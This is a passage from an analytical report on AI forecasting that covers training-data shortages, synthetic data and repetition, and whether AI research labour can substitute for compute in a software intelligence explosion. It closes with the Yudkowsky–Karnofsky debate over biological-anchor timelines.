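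Other sources of human text are less promising. Social media and private messages might delay the shortage by a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy, and competing companies own them. Paying people to write more would be very expensive. According to Villalobos and colleagues, 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

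In a separate study of the limits on training runs by 2030, Epoch AI counted images, video and audio as well as text. It estimated the supply at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, enough for runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, and concluded that electricity would probably run short before data. The top of that range assumes 40 trillion images and seconds of video, each counted as 100 tokens, and ten passes over all the data left after filtering. It also assumes that images can substitute for text, which few experiments have tested.

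The low end of that range would be enough for any training run so far. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 41 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. The slow growth in training compute after GPT-4 has probably also postponed the shortage, since a model that uses less compute than the trend predicted needs less text.

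### Training on the same text again

How long the supply lasts depends heavily on how many times models can usefully train on the same text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes are almost as good as training on new text, but that beyond this the gains from more compute "rapidly diminish", in the words of *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026).

Choosing what to repeat also matters. In one of the 2023 experiments, training twice on the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia worked better than training once on all of it.

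*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how good a model a developer could train with unlimited chips and a fixed amount of text. The experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual methods, models eventually overfitted: they memorised the training text and got worse at predicting other text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

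Two old techniques fixed this. The first is weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards a floor of 3.43. The second technique is to train several models separately and average their predictions. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss than the projected floor for a single model of any size.

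Kim and colleagues estimate that using both techniques together would require 5.17 times less data than the standard recipe, which already includes repetition. Running several models at once takes a lot of compute, but they could train one small model to imitate eight and keep 83% of the gain from averaging. If the 5-fold saving held for the largest models, it would postpone a shortage by nearly two years, assuming demand grew at its old rate of 2.4-fold a year. But their dataset was 75,000 times smaller than Llama 3's, so applying the result to the largest models is a long extrapolation.

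### Sparse models use more text

The estimates so far mostly assume the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, which came from dense models, where every parameter is active for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts instead. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) argues that these models will exhaust the supply of text much faster.

A mixture-of-experts model gets a lower loss than a dense one from the same compute, but it trains best with fewer active parameters and more tokens. Nesov reports that a model with 1/8 of its parameters active should train on about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one with 1/32 active on about 6 times as many. Other experiments agree on the direction. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends more tokens and fewer active parameters as the number of experts rises, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*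 (2026) finds that sparser models have fewer active parameters at every compute budget tested.

Nesov's starting point is 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Meta measured for Llama 3, so he gets ratios of 120 and 240. Training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, which makes the number of tokens equal to the square root of (ratio × compute / 6):

| Training compute | 20 tokens per parameter | 120 tokens per parameter | 240 tokens per parameter |
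|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 41 trillion | 100 trillion | 141 trillion |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 115 trillion | 283 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 408 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,414 trillion |

Nesov expected 2026 data centres to be able to train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the highest ratio, that model would need 400 trillion tokens, or ten passes over a dataset the size of Llama 4 Scout's. A 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP model in 2028 or 2029 would need 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which Nesov thinks would probably not work very well.

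One reader of Nesov's post suspected that repetition would help even less than this. The experiments on repetition used fewer than a trillion tokens, and a dataset of 40 trillion may already contain the same ideas many times in different words. Nesov replied that ordinary scaling laws already account for this redundancy, because the datasets used to fit them contain it too.

The shortage in the last row is real, but the table overstates its effect. A developer short of text can use more active parameters than the ideal, as in the earlier calculation, where using half the text wasted only 16% of the compute. That calculation was for dense models, and sparse models may lose more. Still, extra pre-training compute would most likely become less useful gradually, and developers would use it for something else.

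### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

So far this section has treated data as a quantity of text, but models learn more from some text than from other text. Beren Millidge (2025) claims that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really due to better data. He mostly means data that closely matches the tasks people test models on.

Millidge's main example is Qwen 3. He says its design and training methods are practically the same as those of Llama 2, from 2023, yet it performs far better. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen 3 also trained on huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it similar to the tests. Millidge also points to Microsoft's small Phi models, which improved greatly at a fixed size and amount of compute, and to what developers pay for expert-written data.

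Millidge admits this evidence is weak, calling it "theoretically just vibes". Qwen 3's dataset was larger as well as better, so some of its advantage is ordinary scaling. He also accepts that some progress was algorithmic, such as learning how to do reinforcement learning on language models, though he adds that this also depended on good data. Byrnes's rough breakdown of nanochat gives data more credit than learning algorithms, which fits Millidge's claim, but it is also partly guesswork.

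Whether Millidge is right depends on which measure of progress he means. The well-known estimate of threefold a year measures how well models predict ordinary text, and training on exam questions would do little to improve that. Gundlach and colleagues also accounted for most of the gain without including better data. Millidge's argument applies much more strongly to estimates based on benchmarks, which rise when developers train on similar material.

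Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge among those who think a lack of good data could hold AI back. But they also cite Ho, who argued in a 2024 study that most algorithmic progress lets models achieve more with the same data. If that's right, better methods reduce the need for data and a shortage is less likely.

Millidge proposes training the 2022 and 2025 model designs, each with the training recipe of its year, on both a 2022 dataset and a 2025 dataset, using the same compute each time, and comparing the four results. He would bet heavily that the datasets account for most of the difference. The answer could well depend on how the models are scored, so the experimenters should report both the loss on ordinary text and the results on tests that the 2025 dataset wasn't designed around.

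Better algorithms can be copied for free, but if Millidge is right, each new skill may need its own data, made by people who know the job. On this view, running out of web text matters less because most recent gains came from data that developers made or bought.

### Turning compute into data

A developer that runs short of text can have a model write more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 how much compute this would take if a finished model wrote the training data for a new one with 10 times its training compute. The older model's writing is worse than what the new model needs. But letting a model reason step by step can raise the quality of its output to that of a model with 10 times the training compute, though running it then takes about 10 times as much compute.

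Suppose the new model has N parameters, so training it takes 6N operations per token. The older model that writes its training data is about 3.2 times smaller. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so the older model can write a token with 0.63N operations, or 6.3N if it reasons at length. The higher figure is about as much as the training itself, so synthetic data would roughly double the compute for a training run. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that doubling would cause a delay of six months, which is short given that the supply of data would be unlimited.

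The estimate assumes that the method works for everything a model learns in pre-training, and Epoch AI knew of no developer that had done this successfully at the frontier. When researchers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the generated text can become more uniform and less realistic, a problem known as model collapse. Mixing in human text helps, but a model that only imitates its own writing gets no information about its errors.

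That information can come from checking the model's attempts. A computer can run a program against tests, compare a maths answer with the known one, or determine who won a game of Go. The developer generates many attempts, keeps those that pass, and trains on them. Reinforcement learning works similarly, rewarding the model for successful attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games, used about 100 times more compute to play games against itself than to train on the results.

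The check has to be reliable, though. Suppose a model solves 1% of a set of hard problems, and the check passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones pass, so only 17% of the new training data is correct. A million attempts would produce a hundred times as much data with the same proportion of mistakes. If the model already solved half the problems, 95% of the data would be correct. A poor check therefore does the most damage on problems the model rarely solves, where it has the most to learn.

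In early 2025 it was unclear whether reinforcement learning taught models anything new. Nesov described an experiment that compared models before and after this training, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark, the original models caught up and then solved more of the problems. This suggested that the training mostly made models better at picking answers they could already find, which would limit how much it could achieve.

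This worry looks weaker now. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported from developers' documents that the latest models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours. The same models solve few complex debugging problems. Neither result isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers also improved their pre-trained models in the meantime. Developers have also published little about how ability grows with the compute used for reinforcement learning.

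### What people still have to supply

Even for checkable tasks, someone has to build the tasks and the checks. Developers buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. According to Millidge, these environments include exact copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, along with browsers, terminals and file systems. Developers also pay doctors, people with PhDs and other experts to write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning, and they buy recordings of people doing whole tasks.

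Millidge puts the 2025 revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the largest sellers of such data, at about $1 billion each, and believes most of it comes from big AI developers. Even if OpenAI had been the only customer of both companies, this data would have made up only a ninth of its combined spending on data and cloud compute. This leaves out the pay of its own data staff and the compute it uses to generate data. Millidge finds it plausible that spending on data is growing as fast as spending on compute, 3- to 4-fold a year, but says he doesn't have enough evidence to claim it.

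The small share spent on data suggests, by this report's earlier reasoning about budgets, that developers don't yet see purchased data as their main constraint. Epoch AI expects spending to shift from compute to data if data becomes the bottleneck, and outsiders could look for that shift. But developers may also spend little on data because there isn't much of the right kind to buy.

Training data is most likely to run out before compute for tasks where results take a long time to appear or where only people can judge them. Suppose a model needs 100,000 attempts with feedback to learn a skill, and makes 1,000 at a time. If a computer can judge each attempt in a minute, the practice takes 100 minutes. If it takes three months to learn whether an attempt worked, as it might for a marketing plan or a change in how a team is managed, the practice takes 25 years. More accelerators wouldn't shorten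 the three months. A developer could run more attempts at once, but each would need a real company willing to try the plan.

Cotra used horizon length to model long tasks as needing more training compute. This is reasonable for tasks that a developer can simulate. For other tasks, the main constraints are time and access to the real world, which a FLOP count doesn't include.

One possible way around this is to use a model as the judge. Epoch AI notes that reviewing a research paper or a story is usually easier than writing one, and that language models can be about as good as people at evaluating such work. But when the judge is imperfect, more compute may stop improving the data, as in the invented example. AI companies could also learn from how people use their products. If AI becomes useful enough for ordinary firms to adopt, those firms will produce records of what worked, but only as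 fast as they do the work.

Developers would spend the least if skills transferred widely, so that training a model on code and mathematics also made it a better manager. They would then need only a little data from each new job. Otherwise, they would have to train models for the economy's jobs one at a time. They might manage this with AI building more and more of the training environments, but Millidge expects it to be extremely expensive and slow. He moved his timelines slightly later because models seem to need so much specially made practice.

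### What this means for forecasts

A shortage of data could affect some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Results are easy to check in much of coding, mathematics and algorithm optimisation, so AI could improve rapidly at these, and even speed up its own development, while a lack of data held it back elsewhere.

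Some results in AI research are harder to check than others. A computer can quickly measure whether a change makes a model run faster, but finding out whether a new network design works well at full scale takes a large training run. Even so, a forecast for the automated coder depends less on the supply of data than a forecast for AI that can do any job at a computer does.

For the more general forecast, a forecaster should estimate when there will be enough compute and when there will be enough of the right data, and use the later date. If compute would be sufficient in 2030 but the data for slow, hard-to-judge work would take until 2036, faster chip production wouldn't bring the forecast forward, but transfer between skills or better learning methods could. Lifland's manual adjustment is a rough version of this method, and there's little public data to support a better one.

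Past trends in benchmark scores are a poor guide to the second date. Most benchmarks use questions that a computer can mark, because other tests are slow and expensive to run. The steady rise of the ECI is therefore mainly evidence about tasks that a computer can mark, and the index would have risen about as steadily even if models were improving slowly at everything else.

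## Can more research labour make up for scarce compute?

If AI takes over much of AI research before it can do most other jobs, a developer could have thousands of AI researchers but roughly the same chips as before. How much this would speed up progress depends on how well extra labour can replace the compute used in experiments. At the extreme, progress could keep accelerating on the same chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion.

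### What ten times the labour would buy

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Giving labour and compute equal weight, it is

pace of research = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute and L is research labour, both equal to 1 today, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so ten times as much labour with the same compute gives a pace of 1/(½ + ½ × 1/10), or about 1.8 times today's. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and when σ is 0, it becomes the smaller of K and L.

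| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is below 1, fixed compute limits the pace of research, however many researchers there are. This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. With ten times more labour, the pace is nearly the same at an elasticity of 0.7 as at 0.83, but with unlimited labour it is six times as high at 0.83.

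The table also overstates the gains from AI labour, because AI researchers need chips too. If a developer gets its tenfold increase in labour by moving half its experimental compute to running AI researchers, research still goes 3.7 times faster at an elasticity of 2 and 2.2 times faster at 1. At 0.5, it goes 5% slower than before, because losing the experiments slows research more than the extra researchers speed it up.

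### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from what the four companies in their study bought. Their two models gave different answers about whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers were poor substitutes, companies should have spent a growing share of their budgets on researchers, since cheap compute is little use without people to run experiments on it. Instead, compute per employee grew faster than its relative price fell. In the simpler model, that gives an elasticity of 2.58, well into the range where labour can replace compute.

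The other model treats large experiments as the input instead of compute, because researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. If compute gets 10 times cheaper while those runs grow 1,000-fold, each experiment becomes 100 times more expensive. In this model, companies spent more and more on experiments as their price rose, when they could have hired more people instead. The estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

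Neither number is very reliable. The dataset has only 27 observations, one per company per year, and just two are for DeepSeek. The staff counts include everyone from researchers to salespeople. For many of the years covered, Whitfill and Wu had to estimate wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

The data on research compute are the weakest input. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run constant in their data, although the frontier-experiment model relies on variation in that number. They warn that the model's estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

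The estimate of 2.58 is fragile in a different way. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with another method of pricing compute. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling, though it would be a high one, at around 300 times today's pace. They also point out that if the simple compute model were right, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it greatly.

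### Where the research compute goes

Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments used a third as much compute as final runs. Epoch AI's estimate, given earlier, was that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, which is nine times as much as final runs used. The difference is mostly one of definition. Epoch AI started from reports of OpenAI's total compute spending and estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models it released between spring 2024 and spring 2025, excluding the trial runs that prepare for a final run.

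A constant error of that kind wouldn't affect their elasticities, which depend only on how the ratio changed over time. Outsiders don't know whether it changed.

The 90% includes generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases, as well as experiments (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Denain and Wu drew on new evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Cunningham and colleagues report that the ratios at these two companies are similar to OpenAI's.

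The Chinese companies can copy ideas from richer competitors, so if knowing what works were enough, they could skip most experiments. Epoch AI observes that they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, and doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for having a tenth of the compute.

Even when experiments use a large share of a laboratory's compute, labour may still be able to replace some of it, and the potential saving is large. If better researchers could learn as much from half the experiments, a laboratory that uses 90% of its research compute for experiments would free up 45% of the total, over four times what its final runs use.

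### The argument over a software intelligence explosion

Epoch AI staff have argued that compute would stop an intelligence explosion early. Machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With fixed compute, AI researchers could make the experiments as efficient as possible, but progress would then slow down.

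They had no elasticity estimate for AI research, so they used a study's estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They think this is low enough for an explosion to end before software becomes ten times more efficient. With an elasticity of 0.7, the formula above gives a maximum pace of about 5 times today's.

Tom Davidson, who built the compute-centric framework, replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He accepts that this is the best objection to an explosion but doubts that evidence from factories is a good guide to AI research. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also look only at changes in the number of workers, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well.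 Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

Long-run studies find higher elasticities of substitution than short-run ones. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that people eventually find new ways of producing things that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That may be true of writing code and designing experiments, but if the AIs have to train models to test a new way of doing research, reorganising would also take compute.

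Davidson also argues that the real input is the number of experiments, which better software increases. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those near the frontier, and that their number stays fixed because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that, if this were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments became scarcer, yet progress didn't slow down.

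This is a good point, but it holds only if research produced the measured algorithmic progress. If much of that progress came from running scale-dependent algorithms on more compute, it could have stayed steady even while a shortage of experiments held researchers back.

He also argues that there are several routes to better AI. Developers might extrapolate from tiny experiments, build better tools around existing models, or have AI generate better data. They need only one route that doesn't depend heavily on compute, whereas the CES formula treats research as a chain limited by its weakest link.

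But Davidson's estimate rests mostly on what he finds plausible. Forethought gives a range of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15 for economic studies, which corresponds to elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87 and ceilings of 2 to 100 times today's pace. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what unlimited talent could do with today's chips. He settles on an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. The AI Futures Project's default of 0.87 is in this range.

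Davidson concludes that a compute bottleneck would probably not matter much until labour had grown about 100,000-fold, but his formula suggests it would matter sooner. With 1,000 times more labour, research goes 32 times faster at an elasticity of 1 but only 10 times faster at 0.83. With 100,000 times more labour, the speedups are 316-fold and 20-fold.

He gives a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks, defining it as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year and without more hardware. If efficiency now triples each year, that would require progress at 10.5 times the current pace. The formula can deliver this with about 110 times more labour at an elasticity of 1, or 1,000 times more at 0.83, and can't deliver it at all at 0.7. If efficiency already grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, a pace of 5 times today's would do, which is right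 at the ceiling for 0.7. Some of the disagreement about explosions may therefore come from disagreement about how fast software is improving now. (None of this allows for ideas getting harder to find, which would raise the labour needed.)

Other forecasters were more cautious, even about a milder outcome. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. Davidson's range has no deadline, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

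### Why a faster pace might not last

Software progress accelerates only if each improvement adds enough research to make the next one come sooner, even as ideas get harder to find. Even a large one-off increase in research labour doesn't guarantee this.

Economists define the returns to research as the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research labour, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If labour can fully replace experimental compute, progress accelerates when returns are above 1.

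Whitfill and Wu work out how this condition changes with the elasticity. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the condition applies to the returns multiplied by labour's share of research. If it is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, and an explosion would require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion too. They find that fairly implausible.

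Suppose returns are 2, efficiency has just doubled in eight months, and AI researchers do all the labour. If labour can replace compute completely and researchers don't duplicate one another's work, the next two doublings take 5.7 and 4 months. If the elasticity is 1 and labour's share is one-third, they take 9 and 10 months, because the growing number of AI researchers doesn't fully offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

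Ho and Parker Whitfill used a share of one-third when they reviewed this debate, based on how much laboratories spend on compute and staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their central estimates of the returns as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Multiplying by this share gives 0.63 and 0.42, both well below the level needed for an explosion.

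Ho and Whitfill don't think their estimates can settle whether more research labour can make up for scarce compute. One of their measures of research effort counts published papers, which leaves out ideas from other fields. They are also wary of applying a model made for economies that grow by a few per cent a year to inputs that grow by several factors of ten. Taken literally, the model implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time.

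Some researchers would rather run their own experiments on this question. One would randomly assign researchers to groups with different compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. Another would test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, since compute is less of a bottleneck if researchers can rely on small runs. A third would separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. The most useful tests would be at the scale of the largest models, which only a few companies can afford.

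### Is AI progress sustaining itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the elasticity by going around the whole loop at once. They ask whether a more capable AI adds enough research effort for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or compute. The condition is

returns to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The last term is the slope used earlier, 6.5 points per natural-log unit. They calculate the returns to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They take both to be threefold a year, so the returns are 1. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

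If efficiency rises by 1%, the next model scores 0.065 ECI points higher. If each point adds 15% to research effort, 0.065 points add about 1%, which is enough for another 1% gain in efficiency. If each point adds more than about 15%, the loop accelerates.

The best available estimate of the middle term is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude makes them 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the gain would have had to be nearly 12-fold.

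This calculation is sensitive to its inputs. The next table changes one input at a time and shows how much uplift over those 16 points would have met the threshold.

| Assumption | Research effort needed per ECI point | Equivalent uplift over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| As in Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | 12× |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 790× |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 3.2× |
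| Research compute grows 4-fold a year and is two-thirds of the budget | 18% | 18× |
| ECI slope is half as steep | 31% | 140× |

If Ho's estimate of 10-fold growth in efficiency is right, a true uplift of 4 would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

Research spending is also uncertain. The calculation requires each input's share of the budget, which outsiders can't see. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about $9.7 billion of expenses in 2025 but couldn't separate out staff pay. It also finds that OpenAI's total compute spending is growing threefold a year, but that includes compute for customers.

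Cunningham and colleagues think the uplift of 4 is very likely too high. It comes from people's own impressions and appears in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which isn't the model used for the ECI comparison. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. If research also needs compute, making people four times more productive speeds it up by less than four times. With an elasticity of 1 and a labour share of one-third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

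However, an average over 16 points hides a recent rise. The rise from 1.25 to 4 in Anthropic's surveys took only seven months, in which the index would normally gain about 9 points. Taken at face value, the rise is about 13% per index point, close to the threshold, but the same correction for compute would lower it to about 4%.

### What OpenAI's 100-fold increase implies

Developers' spending on AI researchers provides another way to estimate the missing term. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a company can get more AI labour by running more copies or using better models. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference suggests that one ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. If the company divides its budget well, each ECI point adds research effort equal to that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers.

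A company would have to spend about half its research budget on AI researchers to reach the threshold at the 30% end, and even spending all of it would fall just short at the 15% end. The estimates behind this trade-off date from 2023, and today's models may use extra running time very differently.

OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding inference, mentioned earlier, is hard to interpret because the company didn't give the share itself. The share can't exceed 100%, so it must have been at most 1% at the start. An increase from 0.01% to 1% would leave OpenAI far from the threshold, while an increase from 0.5% to 50% might take it close.

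Either way, a 100-fold rise suggests that OpenAI now considers AI labour worth diverting chips from other uses. The rise also makes progress since early 2026 harder to interpret. If software improved faster in those months, some of the gain came from giving AI researchers much more compute, and their compute can't keep growing at that rate once they use a large part of the total.

### More AI researchers or more capable ones

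Most of these models count AI labour in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds this implausible. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of inference compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do. Tadepalli takes the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, from *GATE*. At that value, automating half of all tasks could speed up research at most about 6-fold, and automating 90% at most about 370-fold. If only capability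 improves, developers spread the same chips over more tasks and gain no AI labour.

An explosion therefore needs both kinds of returns to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns at 1.07, because the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. He estimates capability returns at 3.45, using the growth of METR's time horizons and the share of that growth due to software.

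When he draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The exercise mainly shows how much the result depends on efficiency, which is the lower of the two returns in 80% of cases. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

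Tadepalli's capability estimate looks too generous. He infers how research work divides into long and short tasks from 96 tasks in METR's test suite, and concludes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. At his doubling time of 131 days, AI would take over 94% of the remaining work in about 13 months. But METR chose tasks that were practical to test, and real research probably has more long projects. At the low end of his range, each doubling automates only about 30% of the work people still do.

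More importantly for the compute question, Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out experimental compute. Its chips only run AI researchers. Cutting his efficiency returns to a third of their value, to allow for experiments as before, would give 0.36. His 49% is best read as the result if the need for experiments never slowed research.

### Testing AI research with fixed compute

A direct test would give several teams the same chips but different amounts of AI labour. If a team with ten times more labour improved its software three times faster, that would suggest an elasticity near 1. If the improvement was less than twice as fast, chips would be a serious bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues point out that varying AI labour would be cheaper than randomly assigning human researchers.

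Published measurements are still some way from showing whether more research labour can make up for scarce compute. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure of how well AI optimises things, called the expenditure horizon, and applied it to NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues want to use real training problems to measure what each extra dollar achieves when developers spend it on AI agents, people, or teams of both. Today's benchmarks use artificial problems, and their results are hard to put on a common scale.

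Better research judgement could reduce the number of experiments needed. Some evidence on AI models' judgement comes from Anthropic, which compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. The models from 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. We can't tell from these results how much compute the better choices would save.

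A short trial could also exaggerate the long-run effect, since AI is likely to improve some parts of the software much more than others. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Making the first process 100 times cheaper would roughly double overall efficiency, and further work on it would achieve almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Progress by a team of AI researchers might look self-sustaining while they were improving the first process, so the trial would have to continue until they had to work on the second.

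## Is AI progress waiting for a new idea?

Developers can buy more chips and data and hire more researchers, but some critics of compute-based forecasts think AGI also requires an idea nobody has had yet. If they are right, no amount of compute used on present methods will produce AGI, and an arrival date calculated from compute has little meaning.

### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

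Yudkowsky made this argument at length in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which he debates imaginary versions of forecasters from 1988 onwards. The first is Moravec, whose 1988 book estimated that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive then.

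Yudkowsky explains the failure by splitting the date into three parts. AI arrives in the first year t when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

H is the computing power available, K is what people know about building minds, and R is the computing power they would need given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph H but not K, and they have almost no idea what R is at any level of knowledge. Because knowledge accumulates, R falls over time, so the lines for H and R should eventually cross. But in his view, not knowing K or R is enough to make any calculated date worthless.

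Yudkowsky doesn't think we can predict when AGI will arrive by comparing the number of operations that brains and computers perform. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison is obviously silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks comparing operations would look just as silly if we knew as much about how each uses computation.

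Forecasters can also estimate the wrong quantities. In 1988, programmers wrote chess programs and then ran them, so Moravec had no reason to include a huge separate training phase in his estimate. Cotra did include one, by estimating the size of the network and the number of examples it would train on. Yudkowsky replies that those numbers may not apply to the design of the first AGI.

He also thought Cotra's date was too late, which seems to conflict with calling her method uninformative. His imaginary opponents raise this objection, and he concedes that they have a point. He replies that the method provides very little information about the date, and that he expects AI sooner for other reasons.

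### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra had estimated when one brute-force route would become affordable, without assuming that today's methods would be the ones to succeed. By then, somebody may have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper bound on the date. She treated it as a central estimate instead because other considerations, such as missing datasets and safety testing, pointed to a later date.

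This reply works only if brute force can lead to AGI at all, and Yudkowsky thought it probably couldn't. He guessed that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something not too far from GPT would probably work, given decades to improve it.

The evidence since then favours Karnofsky, because GPT-4.5 roughly followed the scaling trend. But the model was far smaller than the brain-sized network Yudkowsky had in mind, so his guess could still prove right at a larger scale.

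Yudkowsky also cited a half-joking law that forecasters always put AI 30 years away, which fit Cotra's 2020 forecast of a median of 2050. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years, while other people using the same report got 15 or less. This range of forecasts helps defend Cotra against the charge of copying a conventional number, but it also shows how little the method narrows the answer.

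Yudkowsky thought three decades of intensive research would almost certainly produce better methods than deep learning. But Karnofsky saw no reason to be confident that a new paradigm would arrive by 2040. He pointed out that deep learning had already led the field for nearly a decade, and that paradigms may have changed more often before 2012 because fewer methods worked.

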